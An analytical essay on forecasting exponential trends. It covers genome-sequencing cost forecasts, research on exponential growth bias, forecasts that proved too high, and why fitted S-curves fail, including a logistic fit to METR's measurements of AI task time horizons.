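In January 2017 Illumina promised that a genome would eventually cost $100. In May 2022 NHGRI still put the cost of sequencing a genome at $525. A forecaster extending the 2007–2012 trend would have expected $100 by autumn 2014.

NHGRI's series ends in May 2022, so it gives no figure for 2025 or 2026. If the cost kept halving every five years, it would be about $280 at the end of 2026 and would not reach $100 until 2034. This is an extrapolation, and a new machine could disrupt the trend, as the HiSeq X Ten did in 2015. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will produce a single cost curve again, because laboratories now use several kinds of machine for different purposes.

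Vendors advertise much lower prices than NHGRI's figures. Ultima Genomics, an American manufacturer, announced a $100 genome in 2022 and an $80 genome in 2025. These prices cover the materials used in sequencing, while NHGRI's figures also include staff, machines and overheads. The $100 genome has arrived by the vendors' measure, but a laboratory's total cost may still be higher.

Consumer prices are also a poor guide to cost because, as NHGRI warns, they may be higher or lower than the cost of the work. In November 2018, two companies briefly sold whole-genome sequencing for under $200, when NHGRI put the cost at $1,392.

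Sequencing is only part of the expense for a patient. *Assessing the Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of Genomic Sequencing* also counts the time spent obtaining informed consent and interpreting variants, as well as medical care over the following six months. These steps depend heavily on skilled labour, so they may not become cheaper as quickly as sequencing. The geneticist Elaine Mardis asked in 2010 whether the $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis.

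### The cancelled X Prize

People sometimes cite the Archon Genomics X Prize as proof that progress in sequencing surprised experts. The X Prize Foundation, which runs competitions to encourage new technology, announced the $10 million prize in October 2006. According to Katsnelson's *George Church Enters X-Prize Fray*, the original rules required a team to sequence 100 genomes in ten days for under $10,000 each, covering at least 98% of each genome with less than one error per 100,000 bases.

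The foundation cancelled the prize in August 2013, before the contest began. Its chairman, Peter Diamandis, wrote in the HuffPost article *Outpaced by Innovation* that sequencing was getting cheaper and faster "independent of our competition", and that companies could already sequence a genome for less than $5,000. XPRIZE now says the industry had exceeded the prize's benchmarks by 2013.

That is true of the original target of $10,000 per genome. A genome cost about $10.5 million in NHGRI's series when the foundation announced the prize, and less than $10,000 five years later. But the foundation had lowered the target to $1,000 by the time it cancelled the contest, and only two teams had entered, Drug Discovery News reports in *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize*. NHGRI's figure for July 2013 was $5,550, so the industry had not reached the target in force at the cancellation.

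The contest also didn't test whether anyone could meet the accuracy standard, which the foundation had raised to one error per million bases. NHGRI's cost figures are for ordinary draft sequences, so a low figure doesn't mean a team could have won.

The cancellation shows that a $10 million prize was not needed to make sequencing cheap, but it is weak evidence of what the organisers expected. People who offer a prize choose a goal hard enough to justify the money, without necessarily expecting it to take long. At the pace of Moore's law, the thousandfold cost reduction the organisers asked for in 2006 would have taken twenty years, so they were probably hoping for much faster progress.

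### Underprediction, or a plan that roughly worked?

If the cost had fallen at a steady percentage rate between the government's two targets, from $100,000 in February 2009 to $1,000 in February 2014, it would have reached $10,000 in August 2011. The actual cost was $10,497 in July 2011 and $7,743 that October. The planners were nearly right about the fastest part of the decline but too optimistic about the final tenfold drop.

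Extending the cost trend would have been much less accurate than NIH's target, which was too low by a factor of four. From September 2001 to January 2004, the cost fell by about 40% a year. Continuing that decline for ten years gives about $170,000 for January 2014, 42 times the actual cost. In the energy studies, simple extrapolation did better than expert judgement, but in sequencing the experts knew about new laboratory methods that had not yet affected the cost data.

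The planners also didn't have to keep correcting themselves in the same direction, as the IEA did with solar power. A later NIH renewal of the $1,000 call still aimed for about 2014, the date the original call had implied. This gives no sign that the planners underreacted to new information, but it is only weak evidence that they used it well, because a target date is easier to leave alone than a forecast.

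One reason for caution is that the planners helped bring about what they predicted. NHGRI was spending $25 million a year on the two goals, according to the National Research Council. Schloss writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the programme helped fund versions of virtually all the current commercial technologies. Schloss ran the programme and has an interest in its reputation, but if the account is even partly right, NIH's forecasts were easier to get right than an outsider's would have been. The IEA had no such advantage with solar panels, because its projections could not lower their price.

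The dated forecasts are also limited to a few targets and remarks, mostly from funders, companies and scientists working on sequencing, who had reasons to sound hopeful. They include no survey of uninvolved biologists or doctors, many of whom may have expected sequencing to remain expensive. So most experts may still have underestimated the decline. But the people closest to the technology expected sequencing costs to fall much faster than Moore's law, and they expected $1,000 genomes a few years too soon.

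## Do people misjudge exponential growth, and do experts?

The planners of cheap genome sequencing set a target for the fall in cost and a date for reaching it, so they could calculate the required pace. People who judge exponential growth by intuition usually guess too low, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. This bias could affect forecasts in any field, unlike many of the modelling faults behind the solar projections. But it can explain low technology forecasts only if it also affects specialists who have data, software and time to think, and most experiments have tested students or members of the public working without tools.

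### The 1975 experiment

Most accounts of the bias start with *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed participants the first few values of a fast-growing series and asked them to estimate a later value intuitively. In the best-known result, as reported in Teichman and Zamir's law review survey of the bias (2022), 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct value, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

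Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an exponentially growing index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. If it keeps growing at the same rate, about 2.7-fold a year, it will reach 22,026 five years later. They remark that many readers will find this hard to believe.

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the answers with a model that has two parameters. When a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the yearly factor were

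α × e^(βb).

Someone who answers perfectly has α = β = 1. A β below 1 means the person registers only part of the growth, while α raises or lowers every guess regardless of the growth rate. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that for series of numbers, α was 1 or a little more and β was typically below 0.2. For graphs, β was about 0.04. In the example above, α = 1 and β = 0.2 give a yearly factor of 1.22 instead of 2.72, and a prediction of about 400.

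Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, interprets α as an attempt at correction, in which people sense that the series is accelerating more than their estimate allows and raise the estimate, but not by enough. Timmers and Wagenaar report that the better guessers in 1975, and those with relevant experience, differed from the rest mainly in α, meaning that they guessed larger numbers but didn't follow the growth any more closely.

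The psychologist G. V. Jones proposed a different model, in which people fit a simple curve such as a quadratic to the numbers and extend it. Keren replied that the existing data weren't enough to choose between the two models. Reasonable-looking ways of continuing the example series can give very different results, though some of the wrong methods give results close to each other.

| Way of continuing 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Value after five more years |
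|---|---|
| Wagenaar and Sagaria's model (α = 1, β = 0.2) | 402 |
| Repeat the last yearly increase (linear) | 613 |
| Quadratic through the last three values | 1,483 |
| Quartic through all five values | 4,353 |
| Constant growth rate | 22,026 |

### How much does the 1975 result prove?

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and objects that researchers cite it more and more often. Hamann blames later researchers for repeating its errors for decades, and takes the case as a reminder that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential growth.

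The 90% figure is less damning than it sounds, because five years of compounding turn small errors into large ones. In the example series, a participant who took the yearly growth factor to be 2.37 instead of 2.72, an error of 13%, would arrive at half the correct value. Rounding also makes the first step, from 3 to 7, a factor of only 2.33, and anyone who extended the series at that rate would reach about 10,200 and count among the 90%.

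The five numbers also fit more than one curve. The quartic in the table passes through all five but gives a fifth of the "correct" value, so the exercise tests both whether people assume constant percentage growth and whether they can extend it.

Two-thirds of participants guessed less than a tenth of the correct value, which is harder to excuse. In the example, a guess that low implies that the index grew by a factor of 1.7 or less each year, but it more than doubled in every year shown. Participants therefore do seem to underestimate growth, but the study is a poor guide to how much. Experiments that give participants the growth rate provide better evidence, because the correct answer is then a matter of arithmetic.

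### When people know the growth rate

In March 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele ran an experiment of this kind with 459 students at Swiss universities who were not studying science, engineering or mathematics (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). The students were told about a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day. Hygiene and social distancing would slow the growth to 9% a day. Some students saw these growth rates, while others saw the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. The researchers asked them not to use calculators.

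| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |
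| Days gained by slowing the growth | 50 | 60 | 50 |

At 26% growth a day, the median guess was too low by a factor of 67 when students were given the growth rate, and by a factor of about four when they were given the doubling time. The share of students who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%. The doubling time makes the calculation easier because a quantity that doubles every three days doubles ten times in 30 days.

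Asking students for a date instead of a number of cases helped even more. Only 42% of those who saw the growth rate overestimated the time to a million cases, and 21% of those who saw the doubling time did. These shares are comparable with the shares who underestimated the number of cases, because anyone who expects the millionth case too late also expects too few cases on the correct date. The wording of a forecasting question can therefore matter as much as the ability of the person answering it. Energy outlooks give a quantity for a fixed year, which is the form that students found hardest.

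The question about slowing the growth resembles a real forecasting dispute, because forecasters usually choose between a high and a lower rate of exponential growth, rarely between exponential growth and none. Students who saw doubling times estimated 256,000 cases at the higher rate and 15,000 at the lower one, a difference of 241,000, yet their median answer for the number of cases avoided was 82,000. Schonger and Sele point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), a second paper on the same experiment, that the bias on this question is worse than the answers to the simpler questions would suggest.

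Most technologies grow much less over a forecasting period than the fast-growing disease did. The slow disease multiplied about 13-fold in 30 days, as much as a technology growing 25% a year would in a little under twelve years. The median guess for the slow disease was too low by a factor of 2.6 when the question gave a growth rate, and slightly too high when it gave a doubling time. An error of that size would matter in a solar forecast, but a trivial change of wording removed the underestimate.

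### Do people think in straight lines?

Economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them ...". Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) use this definition in their review of the research, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. Someone who linearises assumes that every period adds the same amount as the first, when the amount actually increases. At 7% interest, $1,000 becomes $7,612 after 30 years, but a saver who assumes $70 in interest every year would expect $3,100.

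The best evidence that misperceiving exponential growth changes people's behaviour comes from household finance, where empirical work shows a causal effect on real decisions, according to Schonger and Sele. The mistake hurts both savers and borrowers, because someone who underestimates compound interest will underestimate the reward for saving and the danger of a growing debt.

Pure linear thinking would be easy to recognise, but people's answers usually lie between the straight line and the true curve. Schonger and Sele set out two formulas for this. Stango and Zinman's version shrinks the exponent, so that a quantity growing at rate g for t years appears to grow by

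(1 + g)^(βt),

which is Wagenaar and Sagaria's model with α fixed at 1. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff instead take a weighted average of exponential and linear growth:

α × (1 + g)^t + (1 − α) × (1 + gt).

Here α is the weight on the correct answer, so zero means purely linear thinking.

Both formulas can reproduce any single answer in the Swiss experiment, but each needs a different parameter value for fast and slow growth. For students who saw growth rates, linear thinking would give about 8,600 cases under fast growth and 3,600 under slow growth. The median guesses were 15,000 and 5,000, which imply a weight on the correct answer of less than 1% for fast growth and 15% for slow growth. In Stango and Zinman's formula, they imply a β of 0.39 for fast growth and 0.63 for slow growth. Linearisation therefore describes the median guess well when growth is fast and less well when it is slow.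 Forecasters cannot use a parameter from one of these experiments to correct a prediction about something else.

### Coronavirus cases

Three American studies from the same month used a real epidemic. In the first, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses followed a nearly straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

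These participants were recalling the news rather than extending a series of numbers, so ignorance of the news could produce some of the same pattern. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which the researchers connect with President Trump's statements playing down the virus. Political allegiance probably affected what people had heard or were willing to believe, since it has no obvious effect on their ability to do arithmetic.

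The second study gave half the participants a three-sentence warning that people often forget that the spread speeds up. The warning also included the fact that cases were doubling every three days, which the other participants weren't given. The warned participants' guesses captured more of the true curve, but because they had this extra information, we can't attribute all of the improvement to correcting the bias.

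The third study gives clearer evidence because every participant knew the current number of cases and the doubling time. They then estimated the number of cases 15 days later, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Half of them first wrote down estimates for four earlier dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number. The two groups had the same information and presumably similar beliefs about the epidemic, so the difference must come from how they worked out the growth.

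### Graphs and logarithmic scales

Professionals usually see growth plotted on a chart. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They varied the type of trend (linear or exponential), the vertical scale (linear or logarithmic), the amount of noise, and whether people answered by pointing or by giving a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated noisy exponential growth. The problem is therefore specific to accelerating curves, rather than a general caution about extending trends.

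A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, which helps people predict it but makes individual values harder to read. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours*, showed Lithuanian students made-up coronavirus data for three countries on either a logarithmic or a linear scale. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% of students answered correctly with the logarithmic scale and 60% with the linear one. When asked to read off the number of cases on a given day, 86% answered correctly with the linear scale and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many students using the logarithmic scale took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to mean about 500, when it means about 300.

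The scale also changed the direction of the error. When the students predicted the number for a later day, they guessed too low from the linear chart and too high from the logarithmic one. A forecaster who uses logarithmic charts may therefore avoid exponential growth bias but overestimate growth instead.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that people extended exponential series no better when they saw more data points. In their account, people's main error is misjudging the growth factor, which they then apply consistently. Software easily corrects this error, because a spreadsheet can calculate a growth rate from two numbers in one line.

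### Falling costs are easier to judge

Everything so far concerns quantities that rise, such as installed solar capacity. The bias is weaker, and can even reverse, for quantities that fall, such as solar and sequencing costs. If a product costs $100 and becomes 10% cheaper every year, it costs about $35 after ten years. A forecaster who thinks linearly would subtract $10 every year and expect the product to be free by then, which is too optimistic.

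Timmers and Wagenaar tested 35 students in Utrecht on falling series. One group saw five yearly values and had 30 seconds to predict the value five years later, assuming nothing stopped the decline. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.2 for rising series. The best quarter of the group answered almost correctly, while the weakest quarter did no better than people do with rising series. A second group, asked when each series would reach a certain level, did better still. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the weaker students answered between 1980 and 1982.

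The researchers think falling series are easier to predict because most of the change has already happened by the time people start guessing, and because the series can't drop below zero, which limits how wrong a guess can be. In a second experiment, 27 students looked at pairs of curves, one rising and one falling, that would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment. In 67% of the choices, they expected the falling curve to get there first.

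These results allow a rough check on whether the bias can explain the cost projections for solar power. For series that started near 1,000, the median student had an α of 0.92 and a β of 0.54. Those values give a predicted fall of about 16% a year for a cost that actually falls 15% a year, as the cost of solar systems did between 2010 and 2020, and about 13% for a cost that falls 10% a year. The median student would have been roughly right about solar systems, or slightly too optimistic. The modellers' projections that Way and colleagues collected had costs falling by an average of only 2.6% a year.

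The check is crude, because it applies quick guesses about abstract numbers to a real market, and most of the test series fell faster than solar costs did. But a bias that leaves untrained students about right can hardly explain why energy modellers were so far off. The bias is larger for costs that fall much faster. If a cost halves every year, the same values imply that people would predict a fall of only 37% a year. Sequencing costs fell even faster than 50% a year between 2007 and 2012, so intuition may well have misled people about them, yet the NIH's planners were too optimistic.

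If exponential growth bias were the main reason technology forecasts are too pessimistic, forecasts of rising quantities should be much worse than forecasts of falling ones. Solar forecasts were too pessimistic about both, so something else must have affected at least the cost forecasts. Outdated prices and assumed cost floors are more likely causes.

### Does expertise protect people?

Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. Among the students in the Swiss experiment who had estimated case numbers, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said afterwards that they believed most other participants had guessed too low. Most of these students had guessed too low themselves. Schonger and Sele also note that teaching people about exponential growth partly reduced the bias in some studies and did almost nothing in others.

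The evidence on mathematical training is inconsistent. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues compared students of computer science with students of foreign languages and found no significant difference on any of the five questions. Both groups improved after a short lesson, and the computer scientists improved more. But the study split 95 students by subject and by type of chart, leaving only about 24 in each combination, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Ciccione and colleagues, with more than five times as many participants, found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less.

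Everyday experience may also help. Keren compared people from countries with different inflation rates and found that those used to high inflation had a more realistic β, though it was still too low. In the 1975 study, experienced people mostly had a higher α instead. Living with fast-rising prices seems to have improved people's perception of growth, rather than only making them more willing to guess big numbers.

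Few studies have tested experts. Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer compared laypeople with experts in a 2009 study of economic growth. Lammers and colleagues cite it as evidence that the bias occurs among people with mathematical training or relevant experience, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues list expertise among the factors that seem to have little or no effect on the bias. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite a study in which professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. That is a reason to be careful with logarithmic charts, but it doesn't show that ecologists underestimate growth.

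So experts can share the bias when they rely on intuition. Professionals can also work out compound growth in a spreadsheet, but the experiments provide much less evidence about how they do then, because the researchers usually excluded such aids on purpose. Schonger and Sele asked students not to use calculators, and Timmers and Wagenaar told theirs not to apply formal mathematics.

People can misjudge exponential growth even with a calculator if they don't know what to calculate. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish such conceptual problems from arithmetic ones, which a calculator solves. They offered participants help with the arithmetic in tasks of varying complexity and found that the amount people would pay for it was almost unrelated to how much it would help them. Professionals presumably understand compound growth better than these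 participants did, and most already have the software at hand. But they may not use it when a question doesn't look like a growth problem, or when they give a quick opinion in an interview.

Intuition could also affect a forecast where software leaves choices to its user. An energy modeller chooses growth limits and cost floors, and decides whether a result looks believable. If a model shows solar power growing ninefold in ten years, a modeller with poor intuition for growth may suspect an error and tighten a limit until the result looks normal. This is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it. Expert elicitation is the real setting closest to the experiments, but the elicitations that have been compared with outcomes mostly concerned costs, where the bias is weak.

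### Misperceiving growth or expecting it to slow

Two people can make the same low forecast for different reasons. Suppose solar additions have been growing 25% a year, and both forecasters expect them to be about 3.5 times as high in ten years. The first expects growth to stay at 25% but adds 25% of the starting value each year instead of compounding. The second expects 25% growth for four years and 6% after that, and compounds correctly. Only the first has exponential growth bias. Compounding correctly would raise that person's forecast to 9.3 times the starting value.

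Experiments try to exclude the second kind of reasoning by stating that growth will continue. Timmers and Wagenaar, for example, told participants to assume that nothing would stop the trend. This is harder with a real epidemic, because participants in the third American study who expected a lockdown to work had a good reason to predict less than a 32-fold increase in cases. A low answer was therefore not necessarily a mistake, and only the difference between the groups is clear evidence of misperception.

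The IEA's projections look like linearisation because they show constant annual additions, which make total capacity rise in a straight line. But a model with growth limits, or a belief that the market has matured, could also produce that line.

The IEA and Greenpeace both projected growth rates that were too low, regardless of how they then used those rates. People in experiments also underestimate growth rates when they judge a series by eye, but forecasters who publish percentages have presumably calculated the past rates. It seems more likely that they expected growth to slow.

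Forecasters could help show whether a low forecast comes from misjudging exponential growth or from expecting a slowdown by giving more than one number. They could state both a yearly growth rate and a final quantity, or a quantity for a fixed year and, separately, a date for reaching a fixed quantity. If the two answers conflict, the forecaster has misjudged the growth. If they agree and the forecast is still low, the forecaster expects a slowdown, and others can ask for the evidence.

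## Do forecasts also prove too high, and can a levelling-off be foreseen?

Forecasters who expect a slowdown are sometimes right. To find out how often, we would need a set of trends chosen without regard to how they turned out. We can't use solar power and genome sequencing for this, because people cite them for how far they have progressed.

### The trends people remember

Suppose 100 technologies are growing 25% a year, and each has a 10% chance every year of stalling for good. In ten years they will be, on average, 5.0 times their present size. About 35 will still be growing, and each of those will be 9.3 times its present size. Someone who later studies only those 35 will find that a forecast of 5.0 was too low by a factor of 1.8, although it was right as an average for all 100.

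Studying only the survivors also produces repeated upward revisions. In this example, a forecaster who updates correctly raises the forecast for each surviving technology by 2% to 9% a year. Selection could explain why the IEA revised its renewables forecast upwards, but not by as much as 37% and then 28%, unless the agency put the chance of a stall much higher than 10% a year.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* has a "Hall of Fame" of premature predictions that a trend would level off. It includes United Nations projections that falling birth rates would flatten, Hoekstra's chart of solar projections and a paper on AI. All three were included because the trend continued, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. Alexander misreads WEO, the IEA's World Energy Outlook, as a "World Energy Organization". He also writes that solar deployment grows at the same rate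 every year, although its growth slowed sharply after 2023 and analysts expect the market to shrink in 2026.

### Forecasts that were too high

Nuclear power is the best-known counterexample. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have 3,600–5,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The world had about 350 GW that year, so even the low end of the forecast was about ten times too high. This error is about as large as the one for solar additions in the IEA's 2015 outlook, even though it concerns total installed capacity. However, the nuclear forecast looked about 25 years ahead instead of ten.

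The IEA was too hopeful about carbon capture. Its 2009 roadmap called for 100 large projects by 2020, and the world had 26 commercial plants in operation that year. The roadmap described a route to a climate goal, so the shortfall was a missed target more than a wrong forecast. But Teske's review found that the agency's outlooks were also too optimistic about carbon capture.

Companies have also promised too much. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none at the end of that year. Like the early promises of a $1,000 genome, this prediction came from someone with a product to sell, so it is weak evidence of what independent specialists expected.

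Extending an exponential can fail badly outside technology too. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases of Ebola by the following January if nothing changed. The whole epidemic had fewer than 30,000 reported cases. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* explains that such models can greatly overestimate an epidemic when they omit interventions and changes in behaviour. The stated assumptions didn't hold, as with the IEA's scenarios, but in this case the paper credits the alarming early estimates with helping to bring about the international response that proved them wrong.

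### Reviews of many forecasts

Researchers can avoid some of the selection problem by collecting old forecasts first and checking the outcomes afterwards. Shannon Fye and colleagues did this for a wide range of technologies in a 2013 study. They found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Quantitative methods were more accurate than expert judgement about when an event would happen, though experts were better at predicting whether it would happen. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

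In a narrower 2018 review, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti graded predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. Predictions about gathering and processing information were clearly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons.

Neither review supports the claim that experts generally underpredict. However, reviews of published predictions can't include developments that nobody predicted, so they tend to miss the biggest upside surprises. Predicting that a device will exist by 2020 is also different from predicting how far an exponential trend will run. Farmer and Lafond came closer to testing the latter with their work on falling costs, and found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but they tested simple extrapolation, not human forecasters. Forecast errors therefore seem to vary widely,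 with the underprediction of solar power at one end of the range and the overprediction of nuclear power near the other.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

If trends sometimes stop, a forecaster would like to see the end coming. The obvious method is to fit an S-curve to the data and read off its ceiling. It rarely works, and the logistic function shows why. Let E(t) be the exponential curve that a logistic curve x(t) follows at the start, and let L be the ceiling. Then

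x(t) = E(t) × (1 − x(t)/L).

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached. When a technology is at 2% of its ceiling, the curves differ by 2%, and ordinary measurement errors will hide that gap.

The table shows three curves that start with 25% growth a year and stand at 100 today.

| Ceiling | Ten years ago | Five years ago | Today | In ten years | In twenty years |
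|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.8 | 35.1 | 100 | 509 | 906 |
| 10,000 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 100 | 860 | 4,670 |
| None | 10.7 | 32.8 | 100 | 931 | 8,674 |

The curves' past values differ by at most 10%, while their values in twenty years differ almost tenfold. A forecaster could detect even less than that 10%, because nobody knows the true early growth rate. If it is 26.2% for the lowest curve instead of 25%, that curve matches the pure exponential both today and ten years ago, and differs from it by only 2.4% five years ago. A forecaster would have to use that 2.4% difference to tell a ceiling of 1,000 from no ceiling.

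*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Before that point, even unlimited and perfectly accurate data contain no information about the ceiling. A similar problem can arise when a product spreads first among enthusiasts and later among everyone else, because early sales reflect only how enthusiasts behave.

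Fitting software will still return an estimate. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases came in. The estimated turning point stayed close to the current date until the real one arrived. The estimated ceiling also tends towards twice the current level. A forecaster who trusts such fits will say every year that growth has just passed its peak, as the IEA's forecasts of flat solar additions also implied.

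Predictions of peak oil have a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. The American peak came on time, but world production kept growing, and many later forecasts of an imminent peak have also failed. These forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to expect a limit, since oil is finite.

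Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing the growth rate makes it easier to predict where growth will level off. They drew five noisy points from the early half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they fixed it at its true value. But they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range whose midpoint is the true value. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about cases where the ceiling could be ten or a thousand times the current level.

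In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier fitted curves without such an assumption to simulated data that did come from an S-curve, with noise added. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the middle phase, with more than 40 data points. The fitted curve matched the true one only once the data began to level off.

Real epidemics give much the same result. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that researchers could have detected the turning points of Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak only five to ten days after they happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika epidemic settled once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

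Slower growth is sometimes visible earlier, however. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* fitted a model in which growth could be exponential or slower. Ten days of data couldn't distinguish the two, but 20 days clearly ruled out exponential growth, and the epidemic didn't peak until day 43. The slowdown was detectable because the growth rate had been falling almost from the start. A steady decline in the percentage growth rate is therefore evidence of a slowdown, even though the ceiling remains uncertain. If the rate is still constant, forecasters know only that it can't last for ever.

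### The air-speed record

The aircraft speed record is one trend that did level off. A British jet reached 975 km/h in November 1945, and an American YF-12A reached 3,331 km/h in 1965, an average increase of 6.3% a year. The closely related SR-71 reached about 3,530 km/h in 1976, and that record still stands. If growth had continued at 6.3% a year after 1965, the record would have been about 133,000 km/h by 2025, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

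Alexander describes the record as a series of technologies, from propellers to jets, each of which improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it. The series ended because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step, although the technology for higher speeds existed. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, flew at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it didn't qualify for the record because an aircraft has to take off under its own power.

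No curve fitted to the speeds up to 1965 would have revealed the limit, because the limit depended on what governments and airlines wanted. An engineer could have estimated how fast existing engines could go, and an economist could have asked who would buy anything faster. Alexander himself says that when people understand what drives a trend, they should forecast from that understanding rather than from the shape of the curve.

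### Fitting a ceiling to AI progress

The AI paper in Alexander's hall of fame shows how quickly a fitted ceiling can fail. It concerns METR's chart of task lengths. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation gives each model a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

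p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In its original 2025 study, METR found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons METR measured for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They found that the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. METR had said that a logistic fit put this point far in the future.

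A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The leading models on either side of the fitted curve's inflection point were o3, with a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The curve therefore implied a ceiling of between three and four hours.

The logistic curve fitted the existing data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, as for GPT-2, which could manage only tasks of a few seconds. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't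 fair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

Their paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, puts its horizon at about 12 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The table counts a work week as 40 hours and compares these results with the fitted ceiling and two exponential trends that start from GPT-5.

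| Model | Date of METR's result | Measured horizon | Ceiling of fitted logistic | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3–4 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3–4 hours | 4.3 hours | 8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | 3–4 hours | 11 hours | 45 hours |

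The logistic curve was too low by a factor of three within two weeks and by a factor of ten or more within the year. METR's seven-month trend was also too low, by almost a factor of three in February and nearly four in November. The faster trend was the most accurate. Its success in November is partly circular, because it is the pace that Faisal gives for recent models, but *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated the same pace, about tenfold a year, after METR revised its method in January.

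These comparisons are rough, because METR changed its set of tasks in January and again in November. METR (2026) reported that even after the January revision, the upper bound for one recent model was 2.3 times the central estimate, and that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Still, this uncertainty is too small to reconcile the measurements with a ceiling of three or four hours.

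Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from the newer technique of training systems to reason step by step. Each ability follows its own S-curve. They proved that the product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because each new curve takes off as an earlier one flattens, but that it levels off after the last one. On this view, exponential progress in AI depends on new breakthroughs, much as the air-speed record depended on new engines.

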